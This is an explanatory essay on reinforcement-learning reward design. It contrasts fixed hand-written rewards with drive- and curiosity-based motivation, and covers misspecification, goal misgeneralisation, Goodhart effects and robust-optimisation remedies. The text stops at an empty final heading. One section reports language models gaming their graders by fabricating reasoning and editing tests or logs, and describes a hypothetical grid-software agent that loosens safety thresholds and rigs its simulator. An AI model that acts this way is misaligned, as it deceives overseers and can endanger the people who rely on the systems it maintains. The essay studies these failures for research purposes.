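# Hand-Written Reward Functions and Context-Sensitive Motivational Systems: How Robust Is Each?

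## Rewards, motivation and the ways an environment can change

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximise the total of a number called reward over time. The agent isn't shown the right actions, but gradually comes to favour those that lead to higher totals. In most applications, a person decides before training what will earn reward, and that rule then stays fixed. Animals learn from reward too, but what they find rewarding shifts with hunger, fear, mood, curiosity and company. Some researchers think machines should borrow this flexibility because fixed rewards tend to fail when conditions change. Both "conditions change" and "fail" can mean several quite different things, so judging the proposal requires using these terms carefully.

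### An agent that must eat and drink

One small simulated world can illustrate most of the vocabulary. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, by Booth, Knox and colleagues, adapts it from earlier work. The world is a four-by-four grid with a few walls, food in one corner and water in another. A run lasts 200 time steps, and on each step the agent moves one square, eats or drinks. Eating works only on the food square, and only if the agent is not thirsty. A meal removes hunger for one step. Thirst returns with probability 0.1 on every step and lasts until the agent drinks. A good agent therefore eats until it gets thirsty, walks to the water, drinks, and walks back to the food.

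The *state* is everything about the current situation that affects what happens next: the agent's square, whether it is hungry, and whether it is thirsty. An *action* is one of the six things the agent can do. The *policy* is the agent's learned rule for how likely it is to choose each action in each state. The *reward function* assigns numbers to situations or actions. The simplest one for this world gives 1 for every meal and 0 otherwise.

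An agent that cared only about the next reward would never walk to the water, because walking pays nothing. What it tries to maximise is the *discounted return*, which Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines as a weighted sum of all the rewards still to come:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r_{t+k+1}$$

Here $r_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, which is at least 0 and less than 1, sets how much future rewards count. Suppose the agent is not thirsty and stands three squares from the food. It can first eat on the fourth step, which adds $\gamma^3$ to the return. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that meal is worth about 0.97 of a point now. With $\gamma = 0.5$, it is worth 0.125, and a slightly longer walk would make it worth almost nothing.

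*Value* is the return that the agent can expect from a given state if it keeps to its policy $\pi$, written $V^{\pi}(s) = E_{\pi}[G_t \mid s_t = s]$. Reward and value come apart all the time. Drinking earns no reward in the one-point-per-meal version, yet a thirsty agent next to the water is in a valuable position, because meals lie on the other side of the drink. The environment supplies rewards, but the agent has to learn values, and many algorithms do it by correcting a running estimate after every step:

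$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

The term in brackets is the reward $r$ plus the discounted value of the next state $s'$, minus the value the agent had predicted. It is positive when things went better than expected and negative when they went worse, and the step size $\alpha$ sets how far each error moves the estimate. Because values are records of past experience, they become outdated when the world changes. The agent corrects them only for the states it visits, so it has to *explore*, sometimes taking actions that its current estimates rank below the best.

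### What a meal is worth

The rule "one point per meal" is a *hand-specified reward*, meaning that a person wrote it before training and did not change it afterwards. Under this rule, the hundredth meal earns the same reward as the first.

*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) describes how the reward value of food depends on an animal's internal state. In this account, the body has a *set point* for each internal variable, such as blood sugar or temperature, and *drive* measures how far the variables have moved from their set points. Food is rewarding to the extent that it reduces drive. The same mouthful that rewards a hungry animal has negative reward for an overfed one, because it pushes the body further from its set points.

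Besides drive, biology offers affect and intrinsic motivation. *Affect* covers states such as mood, stress and fear, which psychologists often describe by valence (how good or bad) and arousal (how activated). *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) surveys 52 papers in which a learning agent produces signals of this kind, and in many of the papers the signals also influence how it learns or chooses. *Intrinsic motivation* means reward that the agent computes from its own learning or its own capacity to act, for example from novelty or from how fast its predictions are improving. Moerland and colleagues distinguish it by where the reward can occur, since curiosity can arise anywhere but a reward for food requires food to be present. A *context-sensitive motivational system* is any mechanism of this family, which changes what the agent values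 or how it learns according to its internal state and situation.

The contrast with hand-specified reward is not entirely clean, because someone also has to write the formula for drive and, in an artificial agent, choose the set points. The state in the grid world already includes hunger and thirst, so a designer could write a fixed reward function that gives less reward for food when the agent is full. A biological scheme adds a principle for choosing the reward values. Standard theory has no such principle and, as Yoshida and colleagues point out, leaves the reward to whoever builds the model.

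That person usually proceeds by trial and error. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward that way. Language models now do much of this work. The model proposes reward code, an agent is trained on it, and the model revises the code based on the result. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares such systems and reports that their rewards typically far surpass human-written ones. But these rewards are still normally fixed rules by the time the agent is put to use, so they can have most of the same problems.

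### Four kinds of change

The simplest kind is a change in the world's *dynamics*, meaning what happens when the agent acts. For example, someone moves the water or builds a wall, or hot weather makes the agent thirsty three times as often. A modest change of layout can spoil a reward. One participant in the study by Booth and colleagues wrote a reward that led to the right behaviour when food and water were in neighbouring corners, three steps apart. When they were in opposite corners, nine steps apart, the same four reward values made it optimal for the agent to quench its thirst and stay hungry. Of the 30 participants, 83% wrote rewards that worked in the easy layouts and 47% wrote rewards that worked in the hardest.

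An environment can also change when an *unforeseen object* appears, such as a bush with berries on the grid. The berries may feed or poison the agent, but the reward function has no entry for them, and nothing the agent has learned covers them. *NovGrid* (2022), a set of grid worlds for testing how agents respond to novelty, distinguishes new or altered objects from changes in how the agent's own actions work. A new object may be missing from the designer's list of relevant things, while a change to an action leaves that list intact.

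*Needs* can change even when the world does not. The agent's body may start to require more water per meal, or its owner may decide that some of the food should go to a second agent. In the second case, the hand-written reward function still gives one point per meal, which no longer matches what the owner wants.

Finally, the agent itself can become a *stronger optimiser*, through more training, a better algorithm or more computing power, even if nothing else changes. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, observe that when a reward is slightly wrong, a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one misses, so the poorer one comes closer to what the designer intended. A clumsy agent on the grid may eat now and then because it has not discovered anything that earns more reward.

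Researchers usually classify such changes as *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions an agent was trained or designed for and those it meets later. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) splits a single step of interaction into five components that can shift: the starting state, what the agent observes, how its actions are carried out, the dynamics, and the reward. This scheme is useful for the moved water and the berries. It seems to miss the owner who changes their mind, since all five components stay the same and only the wish behind the reward changes. It also deliberately excludes ordinary improvement of the policy. A test suite built only around distribution shift would therefore miss two of the more awkward cases.

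### Four causes of failure

Suppose that after one of these changes the agent stops getting fed. There are at least four explanations, and they call for different remedies.

1. The written reward was wrong. The designer paid a little for every step without thirst, and the agent drinks forever.
2. The reward was right, but the policy learned another goal. Water always lay in the north-east corner during training, and the agent learned to go to that corner.
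3. The agent relearns too slowly. Somebody moves the water, and the agent goes hungry for thousands of steps while its values catch up.
4. The agent exploits a loophole. A sensor on the feeder counts the meals, and the agent has found that tapping the sensor also counts.

The drinking-forever case comes from the study by Booth and colleagues. The participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for sated but thirsty, and 1 for neither. These values rank the situations reasonably but work badly when added up over 200 steps. The agent can collect 0.3 per step at the water square with no risk, while a trip to the food may leave it thirsty and walking back at −1 per step. With the food nine steps away, the chance of getting there before becoming thirsty is $0.9^9$, or about 39%. Most participants (83%) chose rewards this way, by judging how good each situation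 was, and 53% submitted a reward that failed to encode the task in at least some layouts. This mismatch between reward and task is called *reward misspecification*.

The north-east corner case involves no misspecification, because every reward the agent received was correct. "Go to the water" and "go to the north-east corner" earned the same reward during training, so the rewards did not distinguish between them. This is goal misgeneralisation, a term that Shah, Varma and colleagues reserve for agents that stay competent in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). An agent that bumps into walls after the change has lost its competence, so the term does not apply. It does apply to an agent that avoids every obstacle on its way to a dry corner, because that agent has kept its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a similar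 agent, which avoids obstacles but navigates to the wrong place.

Slow relearning is clearest when the goal stays the same. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, trained agents with eleven exploration methods to get through a locked door with a yellow key. After five million steps, only a blue key would open it. Performance often collapsed, then recovered at very different speeds and not always to its old level. In another test, deadly lava became safe to cross, which opened a shortcut. Only some methods ever found it, probably because of how value learning works. An agent that has learned to avoid the lava never steps on it, so it never collects the experience that would correct its estimate.

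Loopholes are harder to separate from plain misspecification, and Krakovna and colleagues treat the two as one family, but they differ in practice. The drinking agent's reward is wrong as written, and anyone who does the arithmetic can see this without building the grid. The count from the feeder is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants, and it would work well if eating were the only way to raise it. The fault is in an assumption about the world that the designer didn't notice making. Reward hacking is scoring highly on the written reward while doing badly at the intended task, whether through misspecification or a loophole.

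The same kind of change can expose different causes of failure. Moving the water can reveal a bad reward, a misplaced goal or slow learning, and in all three cases an observer may see only a hungry agent standing in the wrong place. One way to narrow down the cause is to compare how much the written reward would give the intended behaviour and the actual behaviour in the new layout. If the intended behaviour would not earn more, the reward is at fault, and further training will entrench the problem. If it would earn more, the fault is in what the agent has learned, and the next step is to test whether continued learning corrects it and how long that takes. In an agent that never stops learning, a misplaced goal may become a case of slow relearning.

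### Measuring robustness

The *true objective* is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. In the grid world, it is the number of steps, out of 200, that the agent spends without hunger. An agent is robust to a change if it does well on the true objective after that change. An agent can collect reward and still do badly on that objective. For example, the agent that drinks forever receives 0.3 for each step at the water with its thirst quenched, but it never eats. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a more serious case from a simulation of care for disabled patients. A policy for scratching an itch reached at least 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

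The definition requires that somebody can measure the true objective. This is easy on the grid, but Booth and colleagues acknowledge that in many real tasks it is not. The person who writes the reward also may not be the person whose wishes count. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), which uses the same food-and-water world, practitioners had to choose rewards that would satisfy someone else's preferences. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two authors rated recordings of trained agents. Their scores correlated at 0.83 for whether the task got done, but at only 0.54 for whether it got done in a natural way. Two raters are very few, though the gap is in the expected direction. An animal has no designer to ask, and the nearest thing to a true objective is survival and reproduction.

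A claim of robustness also has to specify the kind of change and the period of time. Wibowo and colleagues ran three standard algorithms in a grid world, changed one component at a time, and found that the ranking of the algorithms depended on which component they had changed. They also measured the immediate damage from a change separately from how long recovery took and how complete it was. An agent that loses half its meals for a day and then adapts fully may be better or worse off than one that loses a tenth of them permanently, depending on how long the new conditions last and whether the first agent can survive the day.

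A mechanism borrowed from biology may fix one of the four failures but not the others. Reward based on drive would stop an agent from overeating when full, but it would not redirect one that heads for the corner where the water used to be. Curiosity might well lead that agent to the new water, but it would not fix the problem with the feeder's sensor. Some proposals replace the reward, some change how several rewards combine, and some leave the reward alone and speed up relearning. Faster relearning does not help if the reward favours endless drinking, because the agent would just learn to stay at the water sooner.

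## How a fixed reward fails outside the conditions it was written for

A fixed reward function can become wrong when the agent's environment changes. Designers usually tune the function on a handful of maps and then use the agent somewhere else. If the agent encounters an object there that they didn't foresee, like the berry bush on the grid, the function may still give it a score, but the designers didn't choose that score with the object in mind.

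### Lava on a map of grass and dirt

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with a robot that should drive to a target quickly and keep off the grass. The designer expects only grass and dirt, trains a perception system to tell them apart, and bases the reward on its output. When the robot comes to lava, which the system has never seen, the output is meaningless and the reward is therefore arbitrary. If that reward happens to be close to the reward for dirt, and the shortest route crosses the lava, the robot drives into it.

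More testing on the original maps would not have exposed the mistake, because a reward that heavily penalises lava and one that ignores it produce exactly the same driving on a map without lava. The proposed remedy therefore has the robot treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and interpret it based on the environment the designer had in mind.

To make this precise, let $\phi(\xi)$ list the features of a route $\xi$, such as how many grass cells it crosses, and let the reward be a weighted sum of them, $w^\top\phi(\xi)$. The designer wrote the weights $\tilde w$ while thinking of a training environment $\tilde M$. The true weights are $w^*$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in training:

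$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, E\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)\right]\right)$$

The expectation is the true worth of the routes that the robot takes in training when it follows the written reward. The number $\beta$ expresses how good the designer is at the job. Bayes' rule turns the formula round and gives the probability that some candidate $w$ is the true reward:

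$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\, P(w)$$

Here $P(w)$ is the robot's prior belief, $\tilde\phi$ lists the average features of the training routes, and $\tilde Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written. Lava never occurs in training, so its entry in $\tilde\phi$ is zero whichever reward the designer writes, and the weight on lava drops out of both the numerator and $\tilde Z(w)$. If the robot's prior treats the terrain types separately, seeing the reward makes the robot much more certain about grass but doesn't change its belief about lava.

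The robot still has to act on this uncertainty, and simply averaging over it doesn't help. Suppose every cell of a route costs 1 point. A direct route has four cells, one of them lava, and a detour has eight. The robot considers three equally likely cases, in which the lava adds −10, 0 or +10. On average the lava adds nothing, so the direct route scores −4 against −8 for the detour, and the robot drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample a set of candidate weights $\{w_i\}$ and choose the route with the best worst case:

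$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\, \min_{w \in \{w_i\}} w^\top \phi(\xi)$$

The direct route now scores −14 and the detour still scores −8, so the robot goes round.

In the experiments, the training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. Robots that used the inference entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when they had no lava detector and received each cell only as a list of 50 raw numbers. Every method had much more difficulty when the reward depended on a classifier's labels, because the classifier had a fair chance of labeling at least one lava cell as the target. Another test simulated a loophole by using two sensors that agreed throughout training and disagreed afterwards. The robot that used the inference headed for the target on which both sensors still agreed.

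This remedy handles the unforeseen object better than an ordinary fixed reward does, and it takes nothing from biology. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a pot of gold as readily as lava. On the food-and-water grid, such an agent might go hungry beside unfamiliar but edible berries. The method also needs the true reward, or something close to it, to be among the candidates. They expect the best use of the uncertainty to be asking the designer, which requires the designer to be available.

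### Three ways to write the wrong reward

The missing penalty for lava is one design error among several. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sorted such errors into three types and built and tested nine flawed rewards. Their running example is a city that wants shorter commutes and lower emissions. The last column in the table below shows how many of the flawed rewards led to a fall in the true reward.

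| Error | Example from traffic | Harmful cases |
|---|---|---|
| Misweighting: the right considerations with the wrong relative importance | The reward gives too little weight to acceleration, which causes emissions | 1 of 4 |
| Ontological: a different measure of the same concept | Average speed replaces average commute time | 3 of 4 |
| Scope: a measure that covers only part of the domain | The city monitors speed only on highways, and congestion moves to local streets | 1 of 1 |

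The nine rewards covered four simulators: highway traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. In each, Pan and colleagues trained agents on the flawed reward and scored them on the true one. They also varied the agents' capability, mainly by changing the size of their neural networks by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand. Agents with larger networks often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one, and in four of the five harmful cases the true reward fell abruptly.

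The clearest abrupt fall in performance on the intended goal came from a highway with an on-ramp, where the agent controlled some of the cars and its reward was average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Networks above a certain size instead stopped their cars on the ramp. The many cars on the main road no longer had to slow down, so average speed rose. Average commute time also rose, because the passengers on the ramp never reached their destinations. The smaller networks' results would have given little reason to expect this.

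Other kinds of capability mattered besides network size. Giving the traffic agent finer control over acceleration left its flawed reward about the same but lowered its true reward. In Riverraid, one misweighted reward looked harmless as networks grew, but longer training on it first raised the true reward and then lowered it. A reward that passes a test of one kind of capability may therefore fail a test of another.

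Plausible proxies also caused trouble. In most of the cases, the flawed reward and the true reward had a strong positive correlation, even when measured on the behaviour of the trained agent. Only average speed on the merging highway was negatively correlated with the true reward. A designer who checked the correlation on sample behaviour would have approved most of these rewards.

The researchers chose which mistakes to test, so the count of five in nine doesn't estimate how often real mistakes do harm. Whether some cases count as failures also depends on what one accepts as the true objective. The larger COVID networks imposed restrictions early, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. They did worse only because the true reward included the political damage from restricting people before they could see a reason for it. The larger insulin networks lowered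 the patient's medical risk but used more insulin, which made the treatment more expensive for a patient who cared most about cost.

Pan and colleagues also tested three automatic detectors for bad policies, which measured how far an agent's actions departed from those of a trusted, smaller agent. They scored each detector by the probability that it would rank a random bad policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing scores 50%. The best score was 88.9%, but each detector scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks.

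### Why more optimisation makes a proxy worse

Economists call the general pattern *Goodhart's law*: a measure stops being a good measure once people start aiming at it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell described one mechanism for it in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), which Neth restates and criticises in *Against Proxy Optimization*.

In the model, a state of the world is a list of $n$ features, each with a lowest possible value. People value every feature, but resources are limited, and more of any feature uses up more resources. The proxy counts only some of the features. If an optimiser reaches the state that maximises the proxy, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free some resources without changing the proxy. Using those resources to increase a counted feature would raise the proxy,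 so the original state could not have been the maximum.

Neth gives a case with two features, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$. The true value is $x + y$, neither can go below zero, and resources impose the limit $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. The best possible state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Suppose beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is $x$ alone, and the world starts at 3 of each. One possible path looks like this:

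| Stage | $x$ (the proxy) | $y$ | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| Trading beauty for happiness | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| Nearly finished | 4.20 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

The proxy works well at first, so an optimiser too weak to get past the second row would look successful. The losses come late and are steep. The final quarter-point of happiness lowers beauty by two points, because each further unit of happiness takes twice the resources of the one before. The stopped cars on the ramp also fit this description, since the reward omitted the commute of the people inside them.

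The same numbers may explain why misweighting did less harm than ontological errors in the traffic and COVID simulators. If the proxy counts both features but gives happiness double weight, $2x + y$, its maximum lies at about 3.74 and 2.74, where the true value is 6.47, very close to the best possible. A wrong weight distorts the balance between the features but still rewards both, whereas a proxy that omits a feature gives the optimizer no reason to preserve it. Four experimental cases of each type are too few to confirm this explanation, and a weight that is wrong by a factor of a hundred would behave much like an omission.

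### When a fixed proxy does no harm

The theorem shows where the omitted features end up, but it doesn't prove that the outcome is worse. If the same example starts at 2 of each, the true value rises from 4 to 4.25. Optimizing the proxy still reduces beauty to zero, but the true value rises because the starting point was poor and beauty can't fall below zero. Neth also describes a case in which the limit is $x + y \le 5$, the true value is $x + 2y$ and the proxy is $y$. The true value and the proxy reach their maximum at the same point, because a unit of $y$ is worth twice as much as a unit of $x$ and uses the same amount of the limit.

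Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gave a mathematical condition under which optimising the proxy can do unlimited harm. Neth argues that this condition does not capture the problem. It guarantees harm only if omitted features can fall far enough, and it excludes any true objective with a limit to how bad things can get. Neth proposes a replacement that is easier to check against a real case. Some omitted feature must be above its minimum today, and every feasible state in which it reaches that minimum must be worse than today. When both hold, maximising the proxy will eventually leave people worse off than doing nothing. Starting at 3 of each meets this condition, but starting at 2 of each does not.

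The result describes where optimisation eventually ends but not how long that takes, so a proxy may be useful for years. Neth considers the strategy of optimising until the true value starts to fall and then stopping. This requires only a rough sense of whether things are getting better or worse, but even that can be hard to obtain when the damage is delayed or has several possible causes.

Another option is to change the proxy during optimization. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that a proxy can reach the true optimum if it keeps switching to the features that currently matter most and least while the others stay constant. This somewhat resembles hunger, which makes food more valuable when the body is short of it. But someone has to measure every feature and its current importance, and designers use proxies because they can't do this. A motivational system modeled on animals would need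 its own solution to this problem.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, approach the question from the other side and ask how much a designer would have to specify for a fixed reward to be safe. They consider rewards that depend only on outcomes, and an agent capable enough to find the best policy for whatever reward it gets. Their benchmark for harmlessness is a policy that uses no information at all, such as a robot with an untrained network, which falls over and lies there. Maximising a *reward* that contains no information is far more dangerous, because a capable agent would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary target. A catastrophe is a result below a chosen threshold $V^\dagger$ that lies between these two levels. To stay above it, the written reward $\hat r$ must carry at least this much information about the true reward $r^*$:

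$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\sup_o p_{\text{att}}(o)}\; d_{KL}\left(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\right)$$

The left side is measured in bits. On the right, $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward that results from maximising the best uninformed reward. The factor $d_{KL}$ measures the difference between two biased coins with the given probabilities of heads, and it grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome. $p_{\text{att}}(o)$ is the chance that a capable agent could bring about outcome $o$, averaged over the environments it might face. If each outcome is usually out of reach, the designer needs a long list of acceptable alternatives.

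The bound depends heavily on that last quantity. For example, with a threshold of 0.5 and $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2 = 0.001$, the second factor is about 4 bits. If the most attainable outcome has a one-in-a-million chance, the bound is 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is no obstacle. If the chance is one in $10^{15}$, the bound is 500 terabytes. Marklund and colleagues expect real cases to be worse than either. For a coding agent, they suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and that a safe reward might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

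The weakest point is the assumption that learning whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. Human preferences are much more regular. The paper also considers groups of outcomes that share the same reward, and argues that the bound hardly changes if the outcomes in each group are either all attainable or all unattainable. But if a capable agent could nearly always reach some member of a good group, the bound would shrink to almost nothing. The result is best taken as a precise account of the conditions that would make a fixed reward unsafe, and it does not show whether a given task meets them.

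Under a mild condition, even a reward that carries very little information can improve on the harmless baseline if something limits how hard the agent optimises. The argument also does not cover rewards based directly on the agent's actions, such as how closely they imitate a person's, or rewards that the designer keeps correcting while the agent works.

### A correct reward and the wrong goal

In all of these cases, the written reward differs somewhere from the true objective. The experiment that best separates goal misgeneralisation from this problem uses CoinRun, a platform game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to collect a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for collecting the coin, which was exactly what they wanted it to do, and trained it on levels that always had the coin at the far right. When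 they then put the coin in random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

A better formula would not have changed this, because the coin and the end of the level coincided throughout training, like the water and the north-east corner on the grid. The designer could have added a large penalty for leaving a coin behind, but no training level let the agent run past a coin and finish, so the penalty would never have applied. A reward function shapes a policy only through the rewards the agent receives. Changing the agent's experience did help, and when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in even a small share of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it.

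The lava robot and the coin agent both had too little variety in training, which left the reward ambiguous for the robot and the learned policy ambiguous for the agent. The lava robot plans with an explicit reward that assigns no sensible value to lava. The coin agent's reward is correct, but after training only the learned policy chooses its actions. An agent that planned each route afresh from the written reward would find the coin. The same problem can arise with internal rewards based on hunger or curiosity. Even if such a reward is correct in every training situation, the agent can learn a habit that only coincided with it there.

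### Tests and graders as today's written rewards

The driving robots and game players of 2017 to 2022 are now outdated as machine learning, but language models are still trained by writing a rule and then optimising against it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three sources of reward in training these models. The first is a model that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new answers. The second is another language model that acts as the judge. The third is an automatic check, such as a unit test for code or a program that compares the answer to a mathematics problem with the correct one.

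The automatic checks most resemble "one point per meal", since somebody decides in advance what will count as success. Even a test that either passes or fails can be open to reward hacking, because it covers only what its writer thought to check. If a checker looks only at the final answer, a valid derivation and an invented one that ends in the same number earn the same reward. Wang and colleagues argue that this happens with every kind of grader, because each one reduces a complicated goal to a score and so scores some good and bad answers equally. Strong optimisation then favours whichever of the equally scored answers is easiest to produce.

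Their survey orders the resulting behaviour by what the model exploits. At the simplest level, the model exploits surface features of its answer, such as length, formatting or agreement with the user. Models can also fabricate reasoning to accompany a guessed result, or learn the weaknesses of a particular judge. Models that use tools can go further and change the tests or the logs, which is the same loophole as tapping the sensor on the feeder. Marklund and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. If its reward is based on outages and passed simulation tests, the agent can loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then edit the simulator so that the tests still pass. They also point to recent reports of agents modifying unit tests.

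Wang and colleagues list goal misgeneralisation among the terms related to reward hacking, but it is useful to distinguish the two here. They cite evidence that models trained on seemingly harmless shortcuts can deceive or game oversight in other tasks, and that this behaviour can survive later safety training. If so, a fault in the test becomes part of what the model has learned, and fixing the test afterwards would remove the original incentive but not necessarily the behaviour.

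### How far newer remedies reduce reward hacking

Training on human feedback usually includes a penalty for moving too far from an earlier version of the model, because the grader is thought to be most reliable on answers like that model's. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) adopts a definition that Laidlaw and colleagues based on this idea. A proxy is *$r$-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is $r$ across the situations and actions that a trusted reference policy encounters. Elsewhere, the proxy and the true reward may differ without limit. Reward hacking means optimising such a proxy and ending up with less true reward than the reference policy.

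Laidlaw and colleagues optimise the proxy minus a penalty for departing from the reference policy's usual situations. Liu and colleagues instead consider every reward that has correlation $r$ with the proxy and train the agent against the least favourable one. This amounts to maximising a lower bound on the improvement in true reward over the reference policy:

$$r\,E_{\pi}[R_{\text{proxy}}] - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - E_{\pi}[R_{\text{proxy}}]^2}$$

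The formula assumes that both rewards are scaled to have a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy and that the proxy averages zero there. The term $\chi^2$ measures how differently the new policy and the reference policy spend their time. For a policy that scores 1 on the proxy with $\chi^2 = 2$, the bound is 0.46 if $r = 0.9$, so the policy must improve on the reference policy. If $r = 0.4$, the bound is −0.52, so the true reward could be lower than under the reference policy despite the same proxy score.

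Liu and colleagues tested their method on the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulators, on a small grid where the agent waters tomatoes, and on a language-model task in which a reward model with 70 million parameters stood in for one with 8 billion. It had better worst-case returns than the earlier method and stayed competitive on the true reward. On the language-model task, combining several reward models brought only a limited gain in true reward over the reference policy. Because the method maximises worst-case return, its lead there is less surprising than a clear lead on the true reward would have been. The designer also has to supply $r$, and there is no principled way to choose it. The values that worked best ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin.

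A different approach reduces the influence of rewards that look unreliable. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides the estimated value of an action by a number that grows with two kinds of disagreement:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\bar q}{1 + c_1 d_1 + c_2 d_2}$$

Here $\bar q$ is the average of the estimates from several value functions, $d_1$ is the spread among those estimates, and $d_2$ is the spread among the ratings that people, or in this case three simulated annotators, give the action. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ set how heavily each spread counts.

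The main test was a ten-by-ten grid with a goal worth 10 points and three traps that gave a smaller reward, which the designer wanted the agent to avoid. A standard agent made 4,289.5 trap visits over its last 100 episodes, about 43 per episode. It had in effect settled on a trap and kept collecting its reward, much like the agent that drinks forever. The discounting reduced trap visits by 93.6%, to 274. Three established methods that restrain the agent in other ways did not reduce them.

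Average reward also fell, from 165.87 to 1.23. Singha describes this as intended, since the lost points came from the traps. That explains why reward fell, but not why so little remained. At the standard 4 points per trap visit, the remaining visits would have earned about 11 points per episode before any deductions. An average of 1.23 is therefore little evidence that the agent regularly reached the goal. An agent can avoid traps without reaching its goal, like the robot that avoids both lava and gold.

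The method also assumes that rewards are most wrong where disagreement is greatest. This is plausible for lava, which nobody has rated and the agent has never crossed, but less so for an ordinary design mistake in a familiar situation. If the annotators all approve of a bad reward and the agent has visited the situation many times, both kinds of disagreement are small and the method barely reduces the reward. For example, it would not have flagged the 0.3 points per step that kept an agent standing at the water.

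## Why a good reward depends on the learner and its environments

The simplest reward for the food-and-water grid is the true objective, one point for each meal and nothing for anything else. In the experiment that introduced the grid, agents that learned from this reward did very poorly, and many rewards that departed from the objective led to more meals. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) explained this by distinguishing the measure of success from the reward an agent learns from.

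### The optimal reward framework

In their framework, *fitness* measures success over a whole lifetime. For an animal it stands for reproductive success, and for a machine it is the designer's true objective. Evolution, or a designer, tries out reward functions and keeps the one whose learners reach the highest fitness. A follow-up article by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, gives the formula:

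$$r_A^* = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}_A}\; E_{M \sim P}\; E_{h \sim \langle A(r),\, M\rangle}\,[F(h)]$$

Here $A$ is the learner, including its algorithm and all its settings, and $\mathcal{R}_A$ is the set of reward functions it could use. $M$ is an environment drawn from $P$, the distribution of environments in which the learner should do well. The learner spends one lifetime in $M$, learning from reward $r$. The history $h$ records everything it observed and did, and $F(h)$ is the fitness of that lifetime. The two expectations average over environments and over chance, and $r_A^*$ is the reward function with the highest average fitness.

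One of the candidates is fitness translated directly into reward, so the best reward does at least as well as this fitness-based reward on this average. The best reward can do better only if a learner with the fitness-based reward falls short of the best possible behaviour. Both $A$ and $P$ appear in the formula, so a different learner or a different set of environments can have a different best reward.

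The formula contains one search inside another. The outer search, over rewards, captures features common to all the environments, such as the agent having to drink before it can eat. The inner search is the agent's own learning, which captures features particular to one environment, such as which corner has the water.

The $\arg\max$ is too strong as an account of evolution. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that evolution has no explicit objective and only applies a minimal criterion, survival to reproductive age. But Singh and colleagues' argument requires only rewards that give their learners an advantage over others, not a true optimum.

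### What the search found on the grid

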